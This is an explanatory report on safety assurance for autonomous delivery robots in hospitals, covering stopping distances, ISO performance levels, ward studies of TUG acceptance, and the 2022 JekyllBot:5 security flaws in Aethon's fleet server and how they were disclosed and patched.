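# Safety assurance for autonomous mobile robots working around patients and staff

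## What hospital robots do and how they avoid hitting people

An autonomous mobile robot is a wheeled robot that plans its own route and steers around obstacles without tracks or a driver. Hospitals use these robots to carry goods along corridors shared with patients, visitors and staff. Safety assurance means identifying how the robots could injure someone, reducing that risk, and giving others sound reasons to trust the result. Most of its methods come from factories and warehouses, and much of the difficulty is deciding which ones still work on a ward.

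### Loads and routes

Hospital robots carry laboratory samples, blood products, medicines, laundry, waste and meals, according to *Robots in hospitals*, a guide from the German logistics institute Fraunhofer IML. Development of HelpMate, the earliest hospital robot of this type, began in the late 1980s, according to *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot* (Dei, Gandah and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals usually buy these robots because nurses spend so much time on work that is not nursing. The paper cites studies in the United States, Canada and Germany that put this at 30 to 40% of nurses' time.

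Many hospitals already had automated guided vehicles, which follow a fixed path and cannot go round an obstacle. *Autonomous Mobile Robots in Hospital Logistics* (Fragapane, Hvolby and colleagues, 2020) reports that concerns about safety and space keep these vehicles out of wards. Staff therefore still push or carry goods over the "last 50 meters" to the patient. Hospitals want mobile robots because they can cover that stretch, which is also where a robot meets the most patients.

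In one hospital that Fragapane and colleagues studied, a robot moves sterile instruments between ten stations on five floors, opening doors and riding lifts. It delivers about 60 wagons a day and replaces one full-time employee. In another, a robot takes chemotherapy drugs in a locked drawer from a basement pharmacy to the treatment floor. Each dose is made for one patient, has a short shelf life and can cost several thousand euros. Designers cannot simply make a robot stop as readily as possible, because one that stops at every small change in its sensor readings would be safe for passers-by but could still harm a patient by delivering treatment late.

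### Why a hospital is not a warehouse

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company, makes robots that work in hospitals as well as factories. MiR's *Intended use* for its MiR250 base specifies indoor industrial sites "where access for the public is restricted", so the people there are working adults whom an employer can train. MiR relies on this in its safety advice. Its *General safety precautions* warns that the robot may drive over people's feet, and calls for all personnel to be briefed and to wear safety shoes. A hospital cannot count on either precaution with patients, who may be confused and walking around in socks.

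Patients' frailty also makes collisions more dangerous. A nudge that would barely affect a warehouse worker can knock over someone recovering from surgery, and a frail, older patient can break a hip in the fall. A robot that passes between a patient and their drip stand can catch the tubing. Other hazards include beds that overhang their wheels, running children, fire doors that swing shut, and lifts, where a robot and a person in a wheelchair may share a few square metres.

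Emergencies are harder still. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (Sorokoletova and Iocchi, 2024) describes an intensive care unit where staff working on separate tasks suddenly rush to one bed, so the paths the robot had predicted for them are immediately wrong. The robot may then leave that crowded open room for a corridor with few people but many trolleys, where it needs to drive differently.

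### Finding a position and planning a route

HOSBOT, which Dei and colleagues built on a commercial robot base, follows the usual sequence of picking up a cart of boxes and dragging it.

The robot needs a map before it can work. It surveys the area with a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane and measures distances by timing the reflections. Software turns these distances into a floor plan. Engineers then clean up the plan by hand, keeping the fixed landmarks, and mark the zones that the robot must not enter.

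While driving, the robot estimates where it is on that map. It keeps a large set of guesses about its position, shifts each one using readings from its wheels and motion sensors, and compares the laser scan expected at each guess with the actual scan. It keeps the guesses that fit and discards the rest. In HOSBOT, this locates the robot to within a few centimetres.

A global planner plots a route from the robot's current position to its destination, and a local planner repeatedly adjusts the next few metres as people and objects appear. Both treat obstacles as larger than they are, to leave a margin. HOSBOT adds 0.5 metres around obstacles on the global map and 0.8 metres around nearby ones, because a laser scanner may detect only the legs of a table. A depth camera detects objects above the laser's scanning plane.

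HOSBOT's local planner is of a common type, the timed elastic band, which Sorokoletova and Iocchi set out formally. It represents the path ahead as a string of positions and headings with a time interval between each pair. Call the whole string B. The planner searches for the B that makes a weighted sum as small as possible:

f(B) = γ₁f₁(B) + γ₂f₂(B) + …

Each f scores one thing, such as travel time, closeness to obstacles, or demands beyond what the motors can deliver, and each γ is a weight an engineer chose. This produces smooth and efficient driving. But distance from a person is only one term in the weighted sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. That alone is a good reason not to leave the final decision about stopping to the planner.

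Dei and colleagues tested HOSBOT in three hospitals. It completed 15 of 17 runs in Łódź, 19 of 20 in Madrid and all 15 in Utrecht. Its speed limit was 0.6 m/s in Łódź and Madrid and 1.1 m/s in Utrecht. In all three failures, path planning was interrupted when the robot met an obstacle and could not find a way past it. These are respectable results for navigation, but they provide little evidence about injury. The Łódź site was a patient-free part of the emergency department, where members of the project team played patients and staff. In the Madrid runs, one person got in the robot's way. The Utrecht site was busy, but with logistics workers and their vehicles, and the 15 runs there totalled less than two hours of driving.

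### The safety layer underneath

A second, much simpler system beneath the navigation software can override the planner and stop the robot. Its parts are safety-rated, which means the maker has shown how reliably they work. The planner, the map and most of the cameras have no such rating.

Hospital robots avoid hitting people mainly by using a protective field, a zone around the robot in which a detected object triggers a stop. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes a robot with several preset fields. Its safety system chooses among them based on speed and direction, which sensors in the motors measure. The fields grow as the robot drives faster or carries a load, and they bend into a turn. When a safety-rated laser scanner detects something wider than about 70 mm inside the active field, the robot makes a protective stop, an automatic stop that avoids or limits contact.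 It restarts by itself once the field has been clear for two seconds.

Many robots also have a larger warning field, where an object makes the robot slow down but not stop. SICK, which makes such scanners, says in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* that people rarely trigger the full stop as a result. Some robots also have a bumper, a pressure-sensitive strip that cuts the drive on contact. It is a last resort because it works only after the robot has touched someone.

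The distinction between the two systems matters most where they seem to do the same job. An engineer can draw a forbidden zone around a staircase on the map, and the planner will route around it. But MiR tells customers to put up physical barriers such as bollards, because forbidden zones "are not safety-rated". An error in the position estimate or a blocked wheel can cause the robot to enter one. The safety scanners would not help, because they cannot reliably detect a drop in the floor. They can also miss glass, overhangs above the scanning plane and objects below it.

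Because of those gaps, the scanner may miss a drip-stand pole on a ward, since the pole is much thinner than 70 mm. The arm of a fallen patient may lie under the beam, in which case the scanner treats the field as clear. The navigation cameras may well detect both, but the safety rating does not cover those cameras. Scanner makers are working on this. SICK's *High-tech integration made easy* (2023) presents a 3D safety camera for detecting obstacles above the scanning plane, and describes such obstacles as a central difficulty for mobile robots working among people.

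### How reliable a safety function has to be

A safety function is a robot function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person is too close. Engineers grade each one with a performance level from a to e under ISO 13849-1. The level reflects the average chance per hour of operation of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to do its job. The bands below follow IFA (2017), a handbook from the German Social Accident Insurance's institute for occupational safety. The last column converts them into years for a single robot that runs continuously.

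| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

Mobile robots typically need performance level d, according to SICK's *Navigating safety and productivity*. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists personnel detection at that level, with a failure rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, personnel detection would fail about once every 155 years on one robot running day and night, and about twice every three years across a hundred of them. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

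No hospital trial could confirm such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the expected life of each component, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the chance that one cause, such as overheating, disables two channels together. A safety function's level depends on the structure of its circuit as well as its failure rate. For example, MiR's emergency stop is rated d although its failure rate is low enough for e, and its overspeed detection is rated c although its failure rate is within the range for d.

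IFA determines the level a function needs by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way, for instance because the machine moves slowly. A patient on a walking frame often cannot sidestep a slow robot that a warehouse worker usually could, so the same robot could need a higher level on a ward than in a warehouse.

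According to IFA, even a safety function with a good performance level reduces risk only if it was defined correctly. For example, a scanner may monitor its plane at level d for decades without detecting a foot below it. IFA also says that faults in design and software need separate measures from random part failures.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

Stopping takes two stages. During the reaction time t the robot carries on at its speed v while the scanner registers the person and the brakes engage. It then slows at a steady rate a. The stopping distance is

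S = v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and a braking deceleration of 1.0 m/s², travels 0.30 m before it starts braking and 0.50 m while braking, so S is 0.80 m. It takes 1.3 s to stop, including 1.0 s of braking.

That is enough only if the person stands still. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855, 2024) covers people moving towards the hazard, and its latest edition adds a calculation for machines that also move. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A person walking at that speed covers 2.08 m in 1.3 s. Together, the robot and the person close 2.88 m, so the robot has to detect the person at least that far away. The full formula adds distance for measurement error, weakening brakes and an arm reaching past the sensor.

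Suppose instead that the protective field reached only 0.80 m, just enough to cover the robot's own stopping distance. If a person walked straight at the robot, the two would be 2 cm apart 0.3 s after the person entered the field. The brakes would only be starting to act, and the two would collide at nearly full speed. In most corridors people prevent this by seeing the robot and stopping, but a hospital cannot count on everyone to do that.

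If reaction time and braking stay the same, the required gap grows quickly with speed. HOSBOT's speed limits in the trials were 0.6 and 1.1 m/s, and its maximum speed is 1.5 m/s.

| Robot speed | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Distance the person walks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.9 s | 1.44 m | 1.80 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 1.3 s | 2.08 m | 2.88 m |
| 1.1 m/s | 0.94 m | 1.4 s | 2.24 m | 3.18 m |
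| 1.5 m/s | 1.58 m | 1.8 s | 2.88 m | 4.46 m |

At a blind corner, the building limits how far away a robot can detect a person, because a laser scanner cannot detect anyone through a wall. If a person first comes into view 1.5 m away, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s cannot stop in time, however reliable its scanner. It would have to approach the corner at no more than about 0.48 m/s. The scanner will not trigger this slowdown, because nothing is in its field yet. The easiest other way to slow the robot is to mark a slow zone on its map, but a slow zone depends on the same position estimate that makes forbidden zones unfit for safety. A mirror or a door kept open may help more.

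The 1.6 m/s figure is cautious for ordinary walking, which Dei and colleagues put at 1.1 m/s on average, but it does not cover emergencies in which staff run. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. A nurse running to a cardiac arrest at 3 m/s would cover 3.9 m while the robot in the example stopped, and the necessary gap would be 4.7 m.

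### Robots that react, remember and learn

All these calculations assume that the robot always responds the same way to the same scene. This is true of some robots, whose actions depend only on what they sense at that moment, so a tester who recreates the scene will see the same response.

Other robots store information about recent events, so they can act differently in the same surroundings. This is called history-dependent behaviour. The planner that Sorokoletova and Iocchi tested works this way. It starts in a mode they call purely reactive and switches to others when people appear. If a person blocks a narrow corridor and the robot makes no progress for a set time, it backs away slowly until it finds room to let the person by. The corridor can look the same just before and just after that time runs out, but the robot waits in the first case and reverses in the second. A robot that slows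 down for a while after a near-miss, an event that could have caused injury but did not, also shows history-dependent behaviour.

Hospital robots often rely on small amounts of memory. HOSBOT adds a person or a trolley to its global map only if the obstacle stays put for a set period. Even MiR's protective stop contains a two-second timer. An engineer can test a timer completely, but larger memories are harder to test. If a robot's behaviour depends on ten remembered yes-or-no events, each scene can occur with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of those events.

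In the third kind, the robot's software or model changes through learned updates, which are produced by training on collected data. Fragapane and colleagues expect machine learning to suggest better routes from past deliveries. In *The ILIAD Safety Stack*, Molina, Mannucci and colleagues describe robotic forklifts whose software learned how people move through a site, including how the flow changes over the day, and planned routes to keep out of their way. A tester can recreate both the scene and the recent past and still see such a robot behave differently, because its software has changed since the earlier test.

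The forklifts of Molina and colleagues combine all of these. At the top level, the learned maps influence only the route. At the bottom level, a certified laser scanner cuts the motor power when anything comes within 0.4 m, whatever the forklift has learned. This protects people at close range, but a learned route can still take the forklift past more blind corners than before.

### Safety, certification and the safety case

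"Safe" and "certified" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A robot's safety depends on how likely it is to hurt someone in the particular place where it works, and how badly. Certification is a statement by a maker or an outside body that a product meets a written set of requirements, such as those of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. A certified robot can still be unsafe on a ward with conditions that the requirements don't cover, and a robot may never harm anybody even though it isn't certified.

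According to MiR's documentation, the MiR250 leaves the factory as "partly completed machinery". Under the European Machinery Directive, it cannot carry the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European law, until someone has decided its specific use and built it into a complete system. Whoever assembles the system is responsible for this. MiR adds that following its manual will not reduce the risk enough without a complete risk assessment.

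A safety case can connect the two. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the blind corner, it would have to give the distance at which a person comes into view, the robot's speed there and what enforces it, and the measured stopping distance with a full load on a freshly mopped floor. It would also have to include either the reason for believing that nobody runs round that corner or an account of what happens when somebody does.

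## TUG delivery robots and the wards that accepted or resisted them

TUG, a delivery robot from the Pittsburgh company Aethon, has carried goods through hospital corridors since the 2000s. Hospitals have published a good deal about their TUG fleets, and researchers have observed how staff on different wards treated the same robot. These sources contain little about injuries, but they suggest that a robot's safety depends partly on the ward it enters.

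### From HelpMate to TUG

HelpMate, TUG's predecessor, came from a different company, Transitions Research Corporation, which was formed in 1984 and developed the robot over ten years with seven small-business awards from NASA. Danbury Hospital in Connecticut piloted it in 1991, and by 1998 the 600-pound machines were working in 80 American hospitals, according to *Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals* (1998). Six months into a British trial, *HelpMate to ease hospital delivery and collection tasks, and assist with security* (Kochan, 1997) reported problems as well as ideas for further work, such as night patrols. Engelberger's *HelpMate, a service robot with experience* observed that writers had covered the robot's navigation at length but paid little attention to how its human co-workers received it.

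Aethon says it has worked on mobile robots since 2004. UNC Hospitals in North Carolina has used TUGs in its laboratory since 2008. In 2018 it began using them for meals and other services too, and planned a fleet of 18, according to UNC Health Care's *The TUG Robots Are Coming* (2018).

### How TUG gets around

The familiar TUG is about three feet tall, looks like a washing machine from the front and pulls a cart or platform behind it. Newer models drive under a cart, lift it and clamp it in place. The larger of these is 57 cm wide and carries up to 454 kg, according to Aethon's *T3XL*. It can turn on the spot but needs a clear space 157 cm across.

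Aethon's *T3 and T3XL* lists 3D sensors and side-mounted laser scanners but gives no performance level for the function that stops the robot. The new models can also move sideways, which makes them less of an obstacle in an emergency because they can clear a corridor quickly. The director of food services at Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla in California joked that a TUG can now slide out of the way "without having to do a 10-point turn", according to Scripps Health's *Robotic Carts Help Scripps Hospital Deliver Meals*.

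A product listing on Qviro gives TUG's speed as 0.76 m/s, slower than most people walk. KFF Health News' *R2D2's Next Assignment* describes a TUG stopping about 2 feet (0.6 m) from a visitor who had stepped into its path at a San Francisco hospital. That was an easy test because the visitor stood still. By the earlier stopping calculation, a robot at this speed would have to detect a person walking towards it while they were still at least 2.2 m away.

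TUG beeps as it travels and announces its arrival aloud. It can open powered doors and call lifts through a link to the building's systems. Aethon aims to have the lift arrive empty, which reduces the chance that the robot shares it with someone in a wheelchair, though a person could still step in after the robot. Mercy, a hospital group based in Missouri, says its TUGs can react to emergencies and leave the area (Larimore, 2022, *New TUG Robots Assist Mercy Co-workers, Create More Time for Patient Care*).

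Aethon monitors the robots day and night from a support centre, and its staff resolve most problems remotely. In about 3% of cases they have to ask a hospital employee to move the robot or the bed in its way, according to a company representative quoted in Yardi's *Medical Robots*. Remote help suits a robot that has lost its position in an empty service corridor better than one stuck on a busy ward, where a nurse pushing a bed towards it needs it moved at once. The robots' network connections also create a security risk, as flaws disclosed in 2022 showed.

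### The fleets

UCSF Medical Center at Mission Bay, in San Francisco, had one of the world's largest hospital robot fleets when it opened in 2015. Its 25 robots carried medicines, meals, waste, surgical instruments and laboratory samples, according to UCSF's *Higher Tech and Higher Touch* (2015). By early 2016 it had 27. The programme had cost about $6 million, including building changes, and its manager said it had let him hire about 30 fewer people.

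At Mercy Hospital Jefferson, near St. Louis, six TUGs carry meals, laundry, rubbish and medicines. Two serve the pharmacy, and staff open their compartments with an ID and a fingerprint, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023). Parkview, in Indiana, planned for its robots when designing a new hospital. Scripps has ten TUGs, which bring meals only as far as the lift lobby, where staff take over.

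The table combines figures from these hospitals with figures from Parkview Health's *Tagging along with Tugs* (2019), Health Facilities Management's *Robots aid Froedtert Hospital's EVS team* and Aethon's annual customer awards.

| Hospital | Robots | Deliveries in a year | Miles in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 27 (2016) | 157,000 (2015–16) | 19,738 (2022–23) |
| Parkview, Indiana | 13 | 45,288 | about 15,000 |
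| Mercy Jefferson, Missouri | 6 | not given | 5,500 |
| Mercy St. Louis, Missouri | 24 | 297,012 | not given |
| University Health, Texas | 23 | 185,527 | not given |
| Froedtert, Wisconsin | not given | 78,000 | 9,700 |

Some published distances are clearly wrong. KFF Health News reported that each UCSF robot travels about 35 miles a day. For 27 robots, that is about 345,000 miles a year, or 2.2 miles per trip, in a building that UCSF describes as almost three football fields long. Healthcare Dive reported that, before the robots were fully in service, the hospital expected the whole fleet to travel 300 miles a day. The total in the table is about 54 miles a day, or 2 miles per robot, which fits the number of trips much better. Calculating collisions per mile from the 35-mile figure would make the robots look about 17 times safer than they were.

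Aethon does not publish the number of robots now in service. Fierce Healthcare's *Robots Built into Plan at Parkview Regional Medical Center*, a press release from when the hospital opened, gave a figure of more than 400 in the United States. Aethon's current home page, *Your people should not be the transportation system*, refers only to "hundreds of customer sites".

Aethon's yearly totals suggest that its fleet probably numbers in the hundreds, and possibly somewhat over a thousand. Its *We are robo-makers* gives about 5 million deliveries and more than 300,000 miles a year. Each robot in the table covers roughly 730 to 1,150 miles a year, so 300,000 miles would take about 260 to 410 robots. Each makes roughly 3,500 to 12,400 deliveries a year, so 5 million deliveries would take about 400 to 1,400. Aethon also claims "millions of miles" a year on its home page, which would imply a far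 larger fleet, but its awards announcement (Aethon, 2024) puts the figure at hundreds of thousands.

### Mutlu and Forlizzi's study

The best evidence on how wards respond to a delivery robot comes from *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), an ethnographic study of a hospital that was already using TUG. Through observation and interviews, Mutlu and Forlizzi compared medical units, which treat acutely ill patients, with post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth. They used grounded theory, building their explanations from what they saw and heard rather than starting with a hypothesis.

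Medical and obstetric units in the same hospital reacted in opposite ways to the same TUG robot. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023), a review of 47 publications, gives the fullest published summary. Medical nurses barely tolerated the robot, and some staff abused it verbally and physically. Obstetric nurses described their relationship with it as helpful and friendly. One worker there called it "my buddy", according to a *New Scientist* article reposted in Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*. On an oncology ward, people found it extremely annoying, and some threatened or kicked it.

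Interruptions explain much of the difference. A TUG delivery requires someone to stop work, go to the robot, unload it and send it on. The medical wards were noisy and stressful, and emergencies and patient transfers already interrupted work there. Nurses on these wards also had particularly close relationships with their patients, who were very ill, so attending to a robot seemed to take attention away from someone who needed it more. TUG could not detect whether it had arrived at a good time. Crises were rarer in the post-partum units, and staff could more easily fit a delivery into their work.

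Workload also affected who gained from the robot. Boinot explains in *A robot as a co-worker?* that a maintenance worker in the post-natal unit did not have to transport patients and was always there to load the linen. The nurses therefore benefited from the robot with little extra work. Staff on the medical wards felt that the robot took more effort than it saved.

On the medical wards, equipment left in the corridor obstructed the TUG robot and led to collisions with staff, patients or visitors. Staff grew more dissatisfied with each incident. The obstetric ward had fewer of these problems. Ohneberg and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred or how badly anyone was hurt, so their study cannot be used to calculate an injury rate.

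Nurses on both kinds of ward objected when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because they feared it would be in the way in an emergency. The concern still applies to robots such as the pharmacy robot at Mercy Jefferson, which waits up to ten minutes at each stop for someone to collect a delivery. Whether that is a hazard depends on where the hospital has put the stop. The wait could do harm beside the doors of a resuscitation room, but not in an alcove.

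According to Scienceline's *Artificial Emotional Intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi later said that people need few social cues to give a robot a personality, and that where they meet it affects which personality they give it. The same spoken announcement could therefore seem charming on one ward and rude on another. The study covered only one hospital, and the units differed in so many ways that its results cannot show how much each difference mattered. For example, clearing a medical ward's corridors might not have been enough to win over its nurses.

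### Other studies in working hospitals

In *Robots in Healthcare*, Morgan, Abdi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 927 original studies of healthcare robots and found only one of a delivery robot. It was a 2011 study by Summerfield and colleagues of TUGs taking medicines from a pharmacy to intensive care. Later reviewers have emphasised different parts of it.

*Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, presents the results as mostly good. The pharmacy's average time from receiving an order to sending it out fell by 29.6%, and the hospital saved an estimated $14,100 a year. Nurses and pharmacists were satisfied with the robot's reliability, but nurses disliked sorting and storing the medicines, which pharmacy technicians had done before. Ohneberg and colleagues give more weight to this extra work and to breakdowns that delayed medicines and led to additional deliveries, and conclude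 that acceptance fell. In both accounts, the pharmacy gained time while some of its work moved to the nurses, the same imbalance that Mutlu and Forlizzi saw on the medical wards. In a 2009 pilot by Kirschling and colleagues, technical problems and difficulties on the wards also reduced the use of a medicine-carrying TUG.

Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of hospital staff and many kinds of robot, including both of these pharmacy studies. They found that most barriers to using robots stemmed from organisational problems. This fits the ward studies, in which the same machine succeeded or failed depending on who had to attend to it and when.

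Staff in one organisation may also accept one robot and reject another. The Aethon fleet at MultiCare's Tacoma General Hospital, in Washington State, recorded the highest mileage of any Aethon fleet in 2023–24. By 2025 MultiCare had suspended its 14 Moxis, a different make of delivery robot. Nurses said the robots "got in the way", according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, and managers said they did not make financial sense.

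### Why acceptance affects safety

Staff attitudes to the robot affect safety as well as morale. Risk assessors usually assume that people will keep the robot's route clear, heed its warnings and report faults. Resentful staff may instead leave a trolley across its path, ignore its announcements or leave faults unreported. If they kick it, they may also damage the sensors that protect other people. A kick that tilted a laser scanner by two degrees would raise or lower its beam by 7 cm at a distance of 2 m, and a raised beam could pass over a foot.

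Resentment and poor performance can also reinforce each other. A cluttered corridor causes more protective stops, and a stopped robot annoys the people who have to get round it, who then have less reason to keep its path clear. Making the robot more cautious could worsen both problems, because it would stop more often.

For these reasons, a risk assessment done on one ward may not be valid on another. IFA's questions for setting a performance level could have different answers on each. An assessor on the post-partum ward might see a fairly clear corridor, mothers who can mostly walk unaided and a worker waiting to unload. On a medical ward, the same robot would operate around more equipment, more emergencies and patients who cannot move aside. Its failure rate per hour would be the same on both wards, but each failure would be more likely to injure someone on the medical ward.

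At UCSF's children's hospital, young patients follow the TUGs down the hall, and a nurse encouraged a three-year-old to run after one and then showed him how to press its stop and go buttons. ISO's safe-distance calculation does not cover running or children that young. Where staff and patients are especially fond of a robot, people may therefore get closer to it than the assessor expected.

At Froedtert, the cleaning and waste team that runs the robots also teaches other staff how to behave around them. Scripps keeps its robots away from patients' rooms by having staff meet them in the lift lobby, so someone must always be there when a robot arrives. Both measures need to continue as staff change, and neither helps a visitor who has never seen a robot.

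### What the published accounts leave out

When hospitals and Aethon discuss safety, they mostly mean preventing strain injuries among staff. UCSF points out that hospital employees often hurt themselves lifting equipment or moving heavy linen, and Parkview says its robots reduce that risk by moving about 100,000 bags of rubbish a year. This benefit is plausible and could well outweigh the harm from occasional collisions, but neither hospital gives injury figures from before and after the robots arrived.

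Mercy's *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots* tells patients that sensors steer the robots clear of them. None of these accounts reports how often a robot touched someone, whether anybody fell, or how long a robot blocked a corridor. Aethon's awards are for miles and deliveries. No official count of incidents exists, which makes the observations of a neonatal intensive care nurse at UCSF useful. She told a reporter that she had seen TUGs run into computers, glass doors and each other. She also described two robots stuck near the nurses' station, each waiting for the other to pass, and said that the robots had improved over the year.

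High delivery totals cannot make up for this. Suppose Mercy St. Louis had looked carefully for injuries in its 297,012 deliveries and found none. When n independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which here is one injury in 99,000 deliveries. At that rate, Aethon's 5 million deliveries a year would cause about 50 injuries.

Aethon may already hold some of the missing information, since its support centre receives a signal when a robot gets into difficulty. Before extending its fleet, a hospital could ask for records of these signals, sorted by ward and showing how long each robot stood still. The records would not include incidents in which someone stumbled over a robot and walked on, so the hospital would also have to ask its nurses about those.

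## The 2022 security flaws in TUG robots

Each hospital controls its TUG robots through a server on its network. In December 2021, researchers at Cynerio, an Israeli company that sells cybersecurity to hospitals, discovered five flaws that let outsiders send commands through that server. They named the flaws JekyllBot:5. Nobody has reported a real attack, but the flaws put physical safety as well as privacy at risk, because an intruder could control heavy machines moving among patients.

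### The server that commands the fleet

Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) identifies the TUG Home Base Server as central to a fleet. The server constantly exchanges messages with the robots, the lift controls and the computers staff use to direct deliveries. Asher Brass, who led the research, said that one server may handle from a dozen to more than 100 robots, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022).

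Aethon designed the system for remote control and advertised this feature. Robotics and Automation News (2017) reported that new Aethon software would let a hospital's engineers control any robot in their fleet from another site. In Aethon's *TUG autonomous mobile robot is mentioned in RIA article*, a company vice-president said that building every way of recovering from trouble into the robot would make it too expensive and complicated, so Aethon's own staff handle the unusual cases remotely. The commands an intruder needed to drive a TUG therefore already existed, and the server failed to check who was sending them.

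### The five flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the advisory *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* on 12 April 2022. The advisory scores each flaw from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much it compromises the system.

| Flaw | Score | Access it gave |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-1070 | 9.8 | Control of the robots, through the server's command channel |
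| CVE-2022-1066 | 8.2 | Power to create administrator accounts and to change or delete existing ones |
| CVE-2022-26423 | 8.2 | Users' passwords, in scrambled form |
| CVE-2022-27494 | 7.6 | A way to run hostile code in a staff member's browser, through the console's "Reports" page |
| CVE-2022-1059 | 7.6 | The same, through the "Load" page |

An attacker could exploit any of the flaws without an account. Cynerio also states that none required any action by a legitimate user, but CISA's scoring contradicts this for the two browser flaws, which worked only if a staff member used the console.

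Most of the trouble came from a design mistake: the system ran its security checks only in the user's browser, where an attacker can bypass them, and not on the server. The robots carried out any command the server sent, which Cynerio (2022) called "absolute trust" when it announced the flaws.

The severity scores do not account for injury. A flaw that gave the same control over a payroll server would also score 9.8, so a hospital cannot tell from the score whether a hijacked robot could hurt anyone. The public record of the worst flaw, CVE Program's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022), also mistakenly includes the password flaw's description and its score of 8.2. A hospital that ranks repairs automatically from these records could therefore give the robot-control flaw too low a priority.

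### What an intruder could have done

An attacker using the worst flaw could have moved a robot and set its speed, cancelled its deliveries, sent it in and out of lifts, and opened its medicine drawers. They could also have switched off the laser it uses for navigation. With an administrator account, they could have locked staff out of the console and driven a robot with an on-screen joystick while watching through its camera. Cynerio also says an attacker could have shut down lifts and automatic doors.

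Much of this could harm patients without a collision. A robot holding a lift could delay a patient on the way to surgery, and a cancelled delivery could leave ward staff waiting for medicine that is not coming.

Cynerio and Aethon disagree about whether attackers could reach patient data. Cynerio lists medical records among the things an attacker could reach, while Aethon's chief executive told IT Brew that the system "does not interact with any sensitive data". Cynerio documents in detail only access to camera images, floor maps and robot positions. Aethon's statement seems too strong even if the server held no medical records, because a camera in a hospital corridor can capture an open chart or a patient in a gown.

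There is less evidence for Cynerio's warning that attackers could crash robots into people. Cynerio reports that its team sent commands to robots but avoided most of the dangerous actions, and it describes no test in which anyone drove a TUG at a person or an obstacle. IT Brew reports that Brass never tried to exploit the flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Cynerio's account.

### Disclosure and repair

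Brass found the server while working at a customer's hospital, after noticing unusual network traffic that appeared to come from lift and door sensors. That hospital had kept its server off the internet, but others had not. Cynerio says it could have controlled the robots at those other hospitals from its own laboratory.

Cynerio warned the hospitals and reported the flaws to CISA, which coordinated the repair with Aethon before publishing an advisory. Aethon closed firewalls at the exposed hospitals while it prepared the fixes. It also replaced the firmware and updated the operating system on some robots. Version 24 of the server software fixed all five flaws. HHS's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022), an alert from the US health department, passed the advisory to hospitals the day after CISA published it. Publication came four months after discovery, with the repairs already done, which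 is a good result.

The number of robots affected is uncertain. Cynerio wrote of thousands, which is probably too high. Aethon counted more than 150 hospitals, and when it had TUGs in 125 hospitals, it put the total at just over 450 robots, or fewer than four per hospital.

Both companies said they had no evidence of an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. The CVE Program's entry for the worst flaw, which CISA updated in April 2025, still records no exploitation. This lack of evidence is more reassuring about hijacking than about spying. Staff would probably have noticed a robot driving erratically, although they might have assumed that a hijacked TUG blocking a lift was just stuck. But Brass said that somebody could have been photographing charts for a long time and "we would have no way of knowing it", according to WITF's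 *Autonomous robots used at UPMC and other hospitals* (2022).

UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group that uses TUGs, told reporters that its robots were not accessible from the internet. That keeps out distant attackers but may not stop someone inside the building. Brass said that anyone with a laptop in a hospital lobby could have watched the camera feeds. CISA therefore advises hospitals to isolate such systems from their business networks as well as from the internet.

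### Which protections would still have worked

An intruder with complete control of the server can change any speed limit or route the server sets, so these offer no protection. A stop built into the robot's safety hardware still works, provided no message from the server can change it. Software on the robot protects people only if the server cannot alter it or switch it off.

Aethon's patent *Robotic ordering and delivery apparatuses, systems and methods* (Zini, Allen and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest public description of TUG's design. It shows where each protection acts, though the robots in hospitals a decade later may have differed from this design. The table applies the test to the patented design and to what Cynerio reported.

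| Protection | Where it acts | If an intruder controls the server |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure-sensitive bumper | On the robot | Probably works, but only after contact |
| Red stop button | On the robot, for a set time such as 5 to 30 seconds | Probably works, but the robot may then move again |
| Stop for obstacles | In the robot's operating software | Unknown |
| Speed limits | In the map stored on the robot | Probably fail, since Cynerio reported control over speed |
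| Routes | In the same map, which Aethon can change remotely | Fail |
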